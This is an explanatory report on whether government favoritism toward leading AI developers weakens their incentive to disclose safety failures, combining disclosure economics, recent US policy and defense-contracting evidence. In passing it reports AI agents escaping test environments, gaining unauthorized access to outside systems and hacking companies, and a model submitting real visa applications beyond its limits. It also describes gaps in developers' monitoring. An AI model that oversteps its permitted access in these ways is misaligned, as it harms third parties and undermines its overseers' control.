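# Does state favoritism toward leading AI firms weaken their incentive to disclose safety failures?

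## What is state favoritism toward an AI firm, and what counts as disclosing a safety failure?

Governments have long given special help to particular companies, such as airlines, shipbuilders and telephone monopolies. A national champion is a firm whose success a government treats as a national goal, and since 2025 several governments have begun to treat a few AI developers in much this way. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These firms train the most capable models, called frontier models, and their staff are often the first to find out when a model does something it should not. Outsiders often depend on the firm to tell them, so it matters whether government help changes how much the firms disclose.

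State favoritism means advantages a government gives to some firms but not others. It takes five main forms: financial support (including the expectation of a rescue), government contracts, lenient enforcement, legal protection, and permission to keep information secret. They are worth separating because a firm can gain one and lose another in the same week, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

The words "and not others" are hard to apply to help that is general on paper. A tax credit for data centers is open to anyone, but it pays the most to the few firms that can afford to build them. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that support for AI is already, in effect, support for OpenAI. This report counts general help as favoritism to the extent that only a few firms can use it.

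### Money, and the dispute over a backstop

The best-known fight over government money for AI firms came in November 2025. By then OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described the company's earlier requests to the government in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House science office to consider tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27, it asked the same office to extend a 35% tax credit, which Congress had created for chip factories, to AI data centers. It also proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including those making the grid equipment that data centers need.

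Few people noticed the letters, but they did notice on November 5, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government could supply "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let chip financing happen. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." Under such a backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders will offer more money on easier terms.

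OpenAI retreated within about two days. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes his reasoning that the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Officials then told reporters that a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

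Warren was not satisfied, and asked the White House in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released on November 18 whether anyone had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" for any AI firm. Sacks had not answered by late January. She also observed that Altman had disclaimed guarantees for OpenAI but had not objected to industry-wide guarantees, which would benefit OpenAI greatly. Her reading of Altman's words is fair, though Leicht thinks critics were uncharitable in treating every OpenAI proposal, including sensible ones about chip manufacturing, as a disguised bailout.

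The state made no explicit guarantee, but an implicit guarantee may remain, which is the expectation that the state will rescue a firm even though it hasn't formally promised to. Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from this expectation even if no rescue ever comes, because politicians hesitate to withdraw support from a company whose collapse might drag down the stock market, and investors worry less about their money. On this view, Friar's mistake was to state the expectation publicly, which forced the White House to deny it.

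There are good reasons to doubt that the government would rescue OpenAI, and Leicht gives most of them. The government rescued the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 to save jobs, and Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it, but OpenAI employs comparatively few people. A crash would also weaken the claim that its technology is indispensable, other companies could take over its data centers, and AI is unpopular with voters. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, goes further and denies that "too big to fail" exists in the technology industry. Sacks says the United States needs AI but doesn't need OpenAI in particular. Leicht replies that OpenAI's deals tie so many other companies to it that the distinction might not hold in a crisis. Neither side measures whether lenders charge OpenAI less because they expect a rescue, which would be the most direct evidence of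 an implicit guarantee. OpenAI has clearly asked for financial favor, but whether it enjoys such a guarantee is unproven.

### Contracts, secrecy and legal protection

Government contracts are easier to document. In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The money is small compared with these companies' other income. The relationship matters more, because a department that builds its work around a supplier has its own reasons to want that supplier to appear reliable.

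Such work often comes with permitted secrecy. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work with classified information. If one of those models fails on a classified network, Anthropic may be unable to disclose the failure publicly even if it wants to.

Legal protection can take the form of immunity, which spares a firm from suits or penalties, or preemption, which displaces state law with federal law or policy. The main example of preemption is an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot strike down a state law by order, so the effect depends on judges and Congress. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when their systems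 break out of test environments. They find that existing duties come largely from states, with California's in force and New York's and Illinois's due at the start of 2027. If the federal government displaced those laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the American duty to report. Because the state laws bind only developers of frontier models, the relief would go to the leading firms.

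### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power or penalty it has. In a clear example from December 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a small maker of AI writing software. The Trump administration had earlier asked the FTC to review orders that might burden AI innovation.

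The nearest example among the leading firms is larger and less clear-cut. During the summer of 2026, several of them disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission. In September, Trump suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely. On September 29, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

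The companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models. Internal controls will monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and a separate internal team will verify that those controls work. An outside auditor will also assess them, and a board committee will oversee the other layers and make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

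Trump also said of the accord that "it really is a form of protection". Reporters were asking about safety, so he may well have meant protection for the public rather than for the firms. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which quotes the remark, also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports the president. The donation shows closeness to the president, but not what, if anything, the couple received in return.

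Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formal self-regulation in response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. The signatories left room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start", while Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility.

On October 4 Trump announced a body to carry the policy forward, the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group answers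 to Trump and his chief of staff, and it has no budget and no authority from Congress. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). That goal comes close to the definition of a national champion, but it applies to a group of American firms rather than a single one.

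The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late notice of incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Force is also urging agencies to limit the liability of firms that report incidents.

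Whether all this amounts to forbearance is debatable, since the administration has held back from making rules but has not stopped enforcing existing ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the permission for companies to set standards together as a concession by Trump and predicts that the Force will let them form a self-regulatory body. But while Ferguson helps to coordinate with OpenAI and Anthropic, his FTC is investigating both over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and may yet penalize the companies.

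### Favor that a government takes back

A firm can lose state favor quickly, as Anthropic did. It won a Pentagon agreement in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company's products out of defense work.

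Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon, two to one, on a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In mid-November the appeals ruling still stood.

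Four days after losing that appeal, Amodei signed the accord at the White House. So "favored" describes a firm's relationship with particular officials, over particular benefits, at a particular time. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for the limits it wanted on the use of Claude, not for revealing a safety failure, but other firms may still have concluded that displeasing the government would hurt them.

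### China and France

The Chinese state invests in AI firms, buys their products and regulates them, roles that American practice keeps at least partly separate. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, raised more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included funds belonging to the city of Hangzhou. Local governments put models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, into their administrative systems in early 2025. Under rules in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires a security assessment and a filing for chatbots that could sway public opinion. Different offices do these jobs, but officials who learn of a failure may belong to the same state that owns shares in the firm and uses its product.

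French state favoritism toward Mistral, the country's leading model developer, is milder. The public investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving the military access to Mistral's models. But the main rules for such models come from the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. France can lobby for softer rules, as it did in 2023 while the Act was under negotiation, but it cannot decide on its own to overlook a breach.

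### What counts as a failure, and as disclosing it

A safety failure is an event in which an AI system, or the safeguards around it, caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form but submitted incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, but it was still a safety failure because the model acted outside its limits.

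A near-miss is an event that could have become a safety failure but did not. For example, an hour before a test, an engineer might notice that an environment meant to be sealed is connected to the internet, and close the connection. Although a model that tries to escape but is stopped by a barrier is harder to classify, it counts as a near-miss here because the safeguards kept it within its limits. People can learn a lot from near-misses, but there is no victim to complain, so outsiders rarely hear of one unless the firm volunteers it.

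Legal definitions are much narrower. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A firm can therefore stay silent about a safety failure without breaking the law.

The most important distinction is between public disclosure and confidential reporting. Public disclosure means telling everyone, including customers, investors, courts and rivals. Confidential reporting means telling a government body that does not publish what it learns. OpenAI did both after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It notified EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records, and published a technical report. A regulator with a confidential report can demand repairs, but a customer who never hears of the failure cannot switch suppliers, and an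 injured person may not know whom to sue. A firm on good terms with officials might easily do more confidential reporting and less public disclosure, so anyone who measured only one would get the wrong answer.

A firm can be less transparent in several ways. It may disclose later, as Google did when it waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. It may disclose vaguely, admitting to "unexpected network activity" without saying whose network was involved or how. It may tell fewer people, for instance only the victim. Or it may not disclose at all, which leaves researchers with nothing to count.

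The question is therefore whether the same firm, with the same failure, would have disclosed more without the state's protection. A late or grudging disclosure by a favored firm does not settle this, because firms without such protection also delay, often for fear of lawsuits. A long list of disclosures does not settle it either, because a firm that publishes eight of its forty failures looks more open than one that publishes both of its two, and usually only the firm knows its total.

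Researchers can't observe the same failure both with and without state protection, so they have to follow one firm as its protection changes, compare differently protected firms after similar failures, or study industries that governments have protected for decades. Anthropic lost favor with the Pentagon within a year of gaining it, but a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. Over the same period, its models grew far more capable and it prepared to sell shares to the public, which brings its own duty to warn investors. The Pentagon's designation would therefore be only one possible cause of any change in Anthropic's openness.

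## How can government protection change a firm's decision to disclose?

Economists have studied when a seller will volunteer bad news since the early 1980s, and their first answer was that he would do so even when he could stay silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many apples are in each box. He may not lie, but he can be as vague as he likes. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by printing the true number on every box, even those with few apples.

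Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet his customers again because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. The logic is easier to see with several sellers. The best ones reveal their quality to stand out, which makes the silent ones look worse. The best of those then reveal theirs too, and so on until only the worst have no reason to. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) found the same result in persuasion games, where an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, tries to sway a buyer or a regulator by choosing which facts to reveal. The listener's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anyone who withholds a fact is hiding a very bad one.

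If AI developers' customers reasoned this way, they would treat a developer that reported no safety failures as the most dangerous on the market. Developers with only minor failures would hurry to publish them, and the state would have little need to require disclosure.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, outsiders can check the disclosure, and they know when the firm is holding something back.

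Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in 1983. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes his result, a firm that faces a fixed cost of disclosure reveals only news good enough to repay that cost, so a higher cost requires better news. Outsiders still think less of a silent firm, but they can no longer tell whether it is withholding terrible news or middling news that was not worth the expense of announcing. Disclosing a safety failure can be costly because the firm may lose customers or face lawsuits, and a detailed account may show attackers how to repeat the failure.

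Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that no rival could exploit, such as their own earnings forecasts. One explanation is that shareholders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast, so they mark the company down less than they would if they knew he was hiding one. This explanation fits AI developers better than the apple seller example does, because everyone knows the seller has counted his apples. A customer who hears nothing from a developer can't tell whether its models behaved well, nobody checked, or somebody checked and kept quiet.

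People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a piece of information and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the guessers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The informed players' beliefs about how the guessers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding bad news to benefit them. A laboratory game differs greatly from a bank choosing an AI supplier, but the bank will rarely get feedback about failures it never hears of.

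### Penalties and rescues

A firm that hides a failure may have to answer to the law as well as to its customers. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose they catch three in ten and fine each one 300. An offender expects to pay 90 on average. If the authorities charge slightly less than 90 to anyone who confesses, offenders will confess, and the law deters them almost as well as before. The authorities save the cost of looking for people who have turned themselves in, and offenders pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine.

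The bargain works only if firms that stay silent still risk a large enough penalty. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, silence costs 30 on average, and nobody will pay 90 to confess. Firms therefore have less reason to report when the government is lenient toward those that stay silent, even if it also offers generous terms to those that report.

Government protection can also change how much a firm's managers fear failure. The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned factories in socialist economies, which could keep running losses because the state would cover them. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) defines the term broadly enough to include market economies and compares it with other problems of commitment. A government may intend never to rescue a firm, but once the firm is collapsing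 and jobs and other companies are at stake, a rescue can seem better than letting it fail. Managers who foresee this act accordingly. An implicit guarantee softens a firm's budget constraint in this way.

Government protection could make a firm more or less likely to disclose safety failures. A firm that expects help has less to lose when bad news drives customers away, so it can be more honest about its failures. But it also has less reason to prevent them, and its lenders have less reason to look for the ones it hides. If the help depends on officials' goodwill, the firm may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassing them.

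### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A developer learns that one of its models broke into another firm's computers. Publicity would cost the developer R = 100 in lost business, damaged reputation and lawsuits. If it hides the failure and outsiders find out, it pays the same 100 plus a concealment penalty of F = 300. The chance that outsiders find out is q = 0.3. Disclosing therefore costs 100, while hiding costs 0.3 × (100 + 300) = 120 on average.

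The developer discloses, but only by a modest margin. It would hide the failure if the chance of discovery fell below 0.25, or if the penalty fell below about 233. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| What changes | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 | Disclose |
| The penalty F falls to 150 | 100 | 75 | Hide |
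| The chance of discovery q falls to 0.2 | 100 | 80 | Hide |
| The state absorbs half of R | 50 | 105 | Disclose |
| Publicity also costs the firm a favored status worth 200 | 300 | 180 | Hide |

A lenient regulator reduces the penalty for concealing a safety failure, and permission to keep a project secret reduces the chance that the failure is discovered. Both lower the expected cost of concealment without raising the cost of disclosure, and here a modest change in either the penalty or the chance of discovery is enough to reverse the firm's decision.

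Absorbing half of R has the opposite effect. The state might do this by keeping its own contracts with the developer while private customers cancel theirs. Disclosing would then cost the developer 50 and hiding would cost 105, so this protection strengthens the incentive to disclose. It can also offset some leniency. If the penalty also fell to 150, hiding would cost 60, and the developer would still disclose.

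In the last row, the developer also loses its favored status if it embarrasses officials. Publicity then costs 100 plus the 200 that the status is worth, for a total of 300. Hiding the failure costs 0.3 × (300 + 300) = 180, so the developer keeps quiet. A status worth only 29 would have the same effect.

This row assumes that officials punish the embarrassment. If they punish concealment instead, the developer loses its status only if it is caught hiding the failure. Disclosing then costs 100 again, while hiding costs 0.3 × (100 + 300 + 200) = 180, so the status gives the developer a strong reason to disclose. Whether favored firms hide more than others may depend largely on which one officials punish. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have warned companies against late notice. If firms believe them, favor gives firms a reason to report, at least to the government.

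### The confidential route

Now suppose the developer with the valuable status can also send an agency a confidential report, which costs 20 to prepare and cancels the penalty for concealment. Journalists or victims may still expose the failure, with the same probability of 0.3, and the publicity would then cost the developer 300. Reporting confidentially has an expected cost of 20 + 0.3 × 300 = 110, compared with 180 for hiding the failure and 300 for disclosing it publicly. The developer therefore reports confidentially, and the public learns of the failure only if journalists or victims expose it.

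Here officials gain information they would otherwise have missed. But confidential reporting also appeals to the ordinary developer in the first row of the table, which has no special status and would have told everyone at a cost of 100. Reporting confidentially costs it 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50. If the law accepts a private report as a substitute for a public one, that developer stops telling the public.

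The calculation also assumes that the officials who read the report do not hold the failure against the firm. If the developer lost its favored status because of the report, confidential reporting would cost 20 + 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 250, and hiding the failure would be cheaper. A favored firm's report may therefore also need to be kept from the officials who award contracts and subsidies.

Specialists have proposed similar arrangements for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records support for sharing general lessons widely while giving the details of dangerous scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. Participants also asked what would protect a developer from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before anyone had a fix. They suggested a safe harbor, a rule that spares a firm some penalties if it reports in good faith. A safe harbor can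 reduce F, but it can do little about customers leaving, which is part of R.

Developers have even less reason to disclose near-misses, because outsiders rarely discover them. If q were 0.02, hiding would cost 8, and the developer would volunteer a near-miss only if the publicity cost it about 6 or less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, similarly argues that neither insurers nor voluntary reporting systems will get developers to share near-misses that could hurt their reputations, so the government will have to require some disclosure. State favoritism can make little difference here, since a firm without protection would also stay silent.

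### Whether to look for failures at all

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows about its failure. But firms decide how hard to look for failures before deciding what to disclose, and a duty to disclose can make them look less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do, some more cheaply than others.

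When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests its product publishes good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell a firm that withheld bad results apart from one that never tested. Buyers know that some silent firms are hiding bad results, so they pay less for every silent firm's product, but still more than they would for one they knew to be dangerous. When disclosure is mandatory, firms have to publish bad results too. Testing is then worth less to them, so fewer firms test, and the public sees all the results of fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can leave society better off, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which one does.

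Suppose the law punishes only the concealment of known failures, so the developer cannot owe the 300 if it never looked. A failure it doesn't know about costs it 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Once it knows, its cheapest option is to disclose, which costs 100. Finding the failure leaves the developer 70 worse off, so it will look only if catching the problem early saves it more than 70 plus the cost of looking.

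With no penalty for concealment, knowing about a failure would not add to the developer's expected loss, because it could hide the failure and still expect to lose 30. With a penalty of 150, knowing adds 45 to the expected loss, and with a penalty of 300 it adds 70. The added loss stops rising at 70 because the developer then discloses the failure and avoids the penalty. A heavier penalty therefore gets the developer to disclose the failures it knows about, but also gives it a reason to know about fewer. The favored status from the table raises the added loss to 90, since an unknown failure costs that developer 90 on average and a known one costs 180.

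Confidential reporting gives developers more reason to look for failures. It reduces the loss from finding one to 20, the cost of the report itself, for favored and ordinary developers alike. This is a good argument for a confidential channel even though the public learns less from it, because a failure has to be found before anyone can fix it.

The state could also punish a firm for not looking. If the 300 penalty applied to any failure that the developer ought to have checked for, an undiscovered failure would cost it 120 on average, and looking and disclosing at 100 would again be cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if regulators could control testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier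 one. A regulator of frontier models would have to specify which of a model's millions of actions a developer must review.

Developers monitor only some of what their AI systems do. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two cases that it reported, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that act outside their limits. Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four, and its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all internal use. These gaps don't show that either company preferred not to know, since monitoring is expensive and difficult. Hugging Face had strong reason to search thoroughly after OpenAI's agents attacked it, yet its first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that it later recovered. But partial monitoring still creates the doubt that Dye described, because when a developer reports few failures,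 outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it looked for them.

### What each form of favoritism predicts

Lenient enforcement is the clearest reason to worry that protected firms hide more safety failures. It lowers the penalty for concealment, and if regulators stop investigating, it also lowers the chance of discovery, so the firm should disclose less. The firm may also look harder for failures, because knowing about them carries less legal risk. Investigators who later opened its files would then find many recorded but unreported failures. Leniency that a regulator offers only to firms that report failures encourages disclosure, because firms that stay silent still face the full penalty.

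When the government lets a firm keep information secret, outsiders are less likely to discover its safety failures. The firm is therefore likely to disclose less to the public, though officials with access may learn as much as before or more. This prediction is the hardest for outsiders to check because the evidence is secret too.

Government money can make a firm more or less willing to disclose, and the terms matter more than the amount. A tax credit that Congress grants by law to anyone who builds a data center is hard to lose after a bad news story, so it cushions the firm and should make disclosure easier. A loan guarantee that officials can refuse or withdraw is more like the favored status in the table, and the firm may stay silent to keep it. An expected rescue could both cushion the firm and give it a reason to stay silent.

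Subsidies may also reduce the number of failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, which prefer a safer model because they bear costs when it misbehaves. The paper finds that subsidies lead the company to invest more in safety and also raise profits. Audits and fines increase safety investment too, but reduce the profits from using AI. The paper does not cover disclosure, but it suggests that a subsidized firm may report few failures because it had few.

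A government contract gives the firm steady income that does not depend on public opinion, which should make public disclosure less risky. But that income depends on one customer, whose officials chose the firm and may not want to read about its mistakes. The most likely result is that the firm tells the contracting agency early but delays telling the public. A contract that makes concealment grounds for cancellation would give the firm more reason to tell the agency, but no more reason to tell anyone else.

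The predicted effect of legal protection depends on what it covers. Immunity from damages removes lawsuits from R and so strengthens the incentive to disclose, while immunity from penalties for concealment weakens it. Preemption of state reporting laws would remove much of the penalty for silence. Polinsky and Shavell's results give a further reason to be wary of immunity. If a firm has to compensate buyers for all harm, whether or not it was careless, buyers lose little by not knowing the risk, but if it owes them nothing, they depend entirely on what it chooses to tell them.

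Lawsuits also reveal facts, because courts can order firms to hand over documents and employees to testify. Immunity from damages may therefore lower both the cost of publicity and the chance of discovery. If immunity removed half of the developer's R, disclosing would cost 50, and the developer would still disclose unless its chance of being found out fell below about one in seven.

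## Do defense contractors disclose less when the government depends on them?

The American government depended on a few weapons makers long before it depended on AI developers. In fiscal year 2018, ten companies won about $155 billion in Defense Department contracts, and the department has only one supplier for many ships and aircraft. Defense is therefore the obvious place to check whether dependence makes firms less open about their failures.

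Direct evidence is scarce because a researcher would have to know which failures a contractor found and kept quiet. Economists and accounting scholars have instead studied contractors' share prices and sales after fraud news, the quality of their financial reporting, and how often safety inspectors visit them. These results help to estimate how much publicity hurts a protected firm and how likely outsiders are to catch it, but they provide much less evidence about what it chooses to reveal.

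### What fraud news costs a large contractor

Most procurement fraud concerns money. For example, a contractor inflates its labor costs or bills one contract for work on another. Some of it is dangerous, as when a company charges the military for a certain aircraft bolt but supplies an inferior one.

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, tracked share prices around 396 press reports of 249 alleged procurement frauds at 98 companies from 1983 to 1995. Contractors outside the Pentagon's top 100 lost market value when the news broke and government revenue afterwards, and those that relied more on government contracts lost more. Companies in the top 100 lost almost nothing on either measure. The gap remained after controlling for company size, type of fraud and previous offenses.

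The usual explanation is that the government can't punish a supplier it needs without hurting itself. *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019) collects examples from the 1980s. The government suspended General Dynamics, then gave it $892 million in new contracts on the day the suspension ended. In 1989 it barred Boeing's Washington office from contract work because Boeing had mishandled planning documents, but that office supplied no goods or services to the government.

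This doesn't mean that large contractors hide more. As in the previous section's example, that depends on whether the government is also lenient about concealment, which can't be inferred from share prices.

McLaughlin and Rowe, two Air Force fraud investigators writing a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, asked whether fines deter fraud. They found 511 fraud cases involving 96 contractors between 1995 and 2018, with about $13.5 billion in fines, in a database from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The ten largest contractors accounted for 332 cases and $7.4 billion in fines. Those fines equal 4.8% of what the Pentagon awarded the same ten companies in 2018 alone, though more than a quarter of the fines came from McKesson, which mainly distributes drugs.

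Their statistical test covers only 2012 to 2017 and uses 1,021 observations, each covering one company in one year. They found little or no relationship between fines and fraud, and concluded that the Pentagon should consider larger fines or other tools.

The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. McLaughlin and Rowe call the effect close to zero, but they measure it per dollar of fine. Their preferred estimate implies that a $100 million fine lowers the chance of fraud by about seven percentage points, though the margin of error includes zero. Their estimates for one to five years later range from a three-point rise to a one-point fall, and none differs reliably from zero. They also report fraud in 213 of the 1,021 observations, or 21%, but their summary table gives an average of 78%, so they may have reversed the coding somewhere.

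A more basic problem is timing, because the database relies on Justice Department press releases and a company may pay a fine three to five years after the fraud. It also includes only detected frauds, so a company that responded to a large fine by hiding its next fraud more carefully would appear to have reformed.

### What agencies do after an accusation

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied how the government responds as a customer when firms are accused of fraud. They examined 296 whistleblower accusations made between 2000 and 2012 in qui tam suits, which private people bring on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. They obtained the court filings through freedom-of-information requests, so their sample did not depend on which cases reached the newspapers. They compared the accused firms' contracts with those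 of other firms over a four-year window around each filing.

Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused firms, but they replaced about 14% of cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's reported costs plus a profit, which gives the contractor a chance to inflate those costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm bears any overrun.

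When an investigation ended in a settlement, the agencies did cut the contracts' value, by about 15%. So agencies can punish a supplier, at least in a sample that was not limited to the largest suppliers. Courts keep these suits secret while the Justice Department investigates, so the cut came after the accusation had gained credibility and after the public could learn of it. The study can't separate the effect of credibility from the effect of publicity. If publicity contributed to the cut, a confidential report about a failure would put less pressure on a favored firm than a public one.

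The Pentagon has kept awarding contracts to companies with a record of fraud cases. Aftergood (2019), in *Defense Contracting Fraud*, describes a department report to Congress that recorded 1,059 criminal cases of contracting fraud from 2013 to 2017. In those years the department signed more than 15 million contracts, worth over $334 billion, with companies that had faced indictment, fines, convictions or settlements over fraud. That total includes honest work, so McLaughlin and Rowe overstate the problem when they write that fraud "permeated" these contracts. The report named only nine of the firms, and it became public only through a freedom-of-information request.

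### Why contractors report more to investors

Contractors don't seem to be secretive in general. Samuels (2018), in *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, later published in the *Accounting Review*, found that companies with government contracts tell investors more than similar companies without them. The study matched more than $7 trillion of US contracts from 2000 to 2016 to listed companies, which gave 79,383 yearly observations, 23,182 of them from firms with contracts.

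Samuels measured openness by whether managers published forecasts, how many they published and on how many subjects, how soon the company announced its earnings, and how often its share price went a whole day without changing. When a price rarely changes, it is often because few people trade the stock, which can mean that investors lack information about it. Firms with the largest contracts relative to their sales were about ten percentage points more likely to issue a forecast than firms with no contracts. They also issued about two more forecasts a year, against an average of nearly five, and announced earnings two and a half days sooner.

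Companies might disclose more after winning a contract because they like to share good news. To address this objection, Samuels looked at what happened when the government started to monitor existing contractors more closely. In the late 1960s Congress suspected defense firms of manipulating their costs to make excessive profits. In 1970 it created the Cost Accounting Standards Board, which set uniform accounting rules for defense contractors and made them describe their methods in writing. The industry opposed the change.

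Samuels compared 72 of the top 100 military contractors with 2,832 other firms in the same industries from 1966 to 1974. Before 1970, the contractors' shares went without a price change more often than the other firms' shares. After the board was created, the gap closed, and by 1973 it had reversed. Within a given company, the proportion of days without a price change fell by about two percentage points, or five trading days a year.

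This is the best evidence that government business can make a firm more open, but it has limits. Samuels had no forecasts or announcement dates for those years and relied on share trading alone, which also depends on investors' interest in defense, and the Vietnam War was winding down over the same period. Samuels also found that companies that already made forecasts made more of them after winning their first contract, but found no change in whether companies made forecasts at all.

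Samuels attributes the improvement to auditing. Before paying, the government may check a contractor's timesheets, overhead rates and accounting system, and a company that knows its own costs better can forecast its earnings better. The link between contracts and openness was stronger where the contract terms required more scrutiny, such as when the firm had to submit detailed cost data. Similarly, *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* reports that firms that win contracts underpay their workers less, partly because their internal controls improve.

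A government that depends on its contractors can still get good information if it audits what it buys. But its auditors look mostly at costs, so a contractor could keep excellent accounts and still hide a product defect, which Samuels's data would not show.

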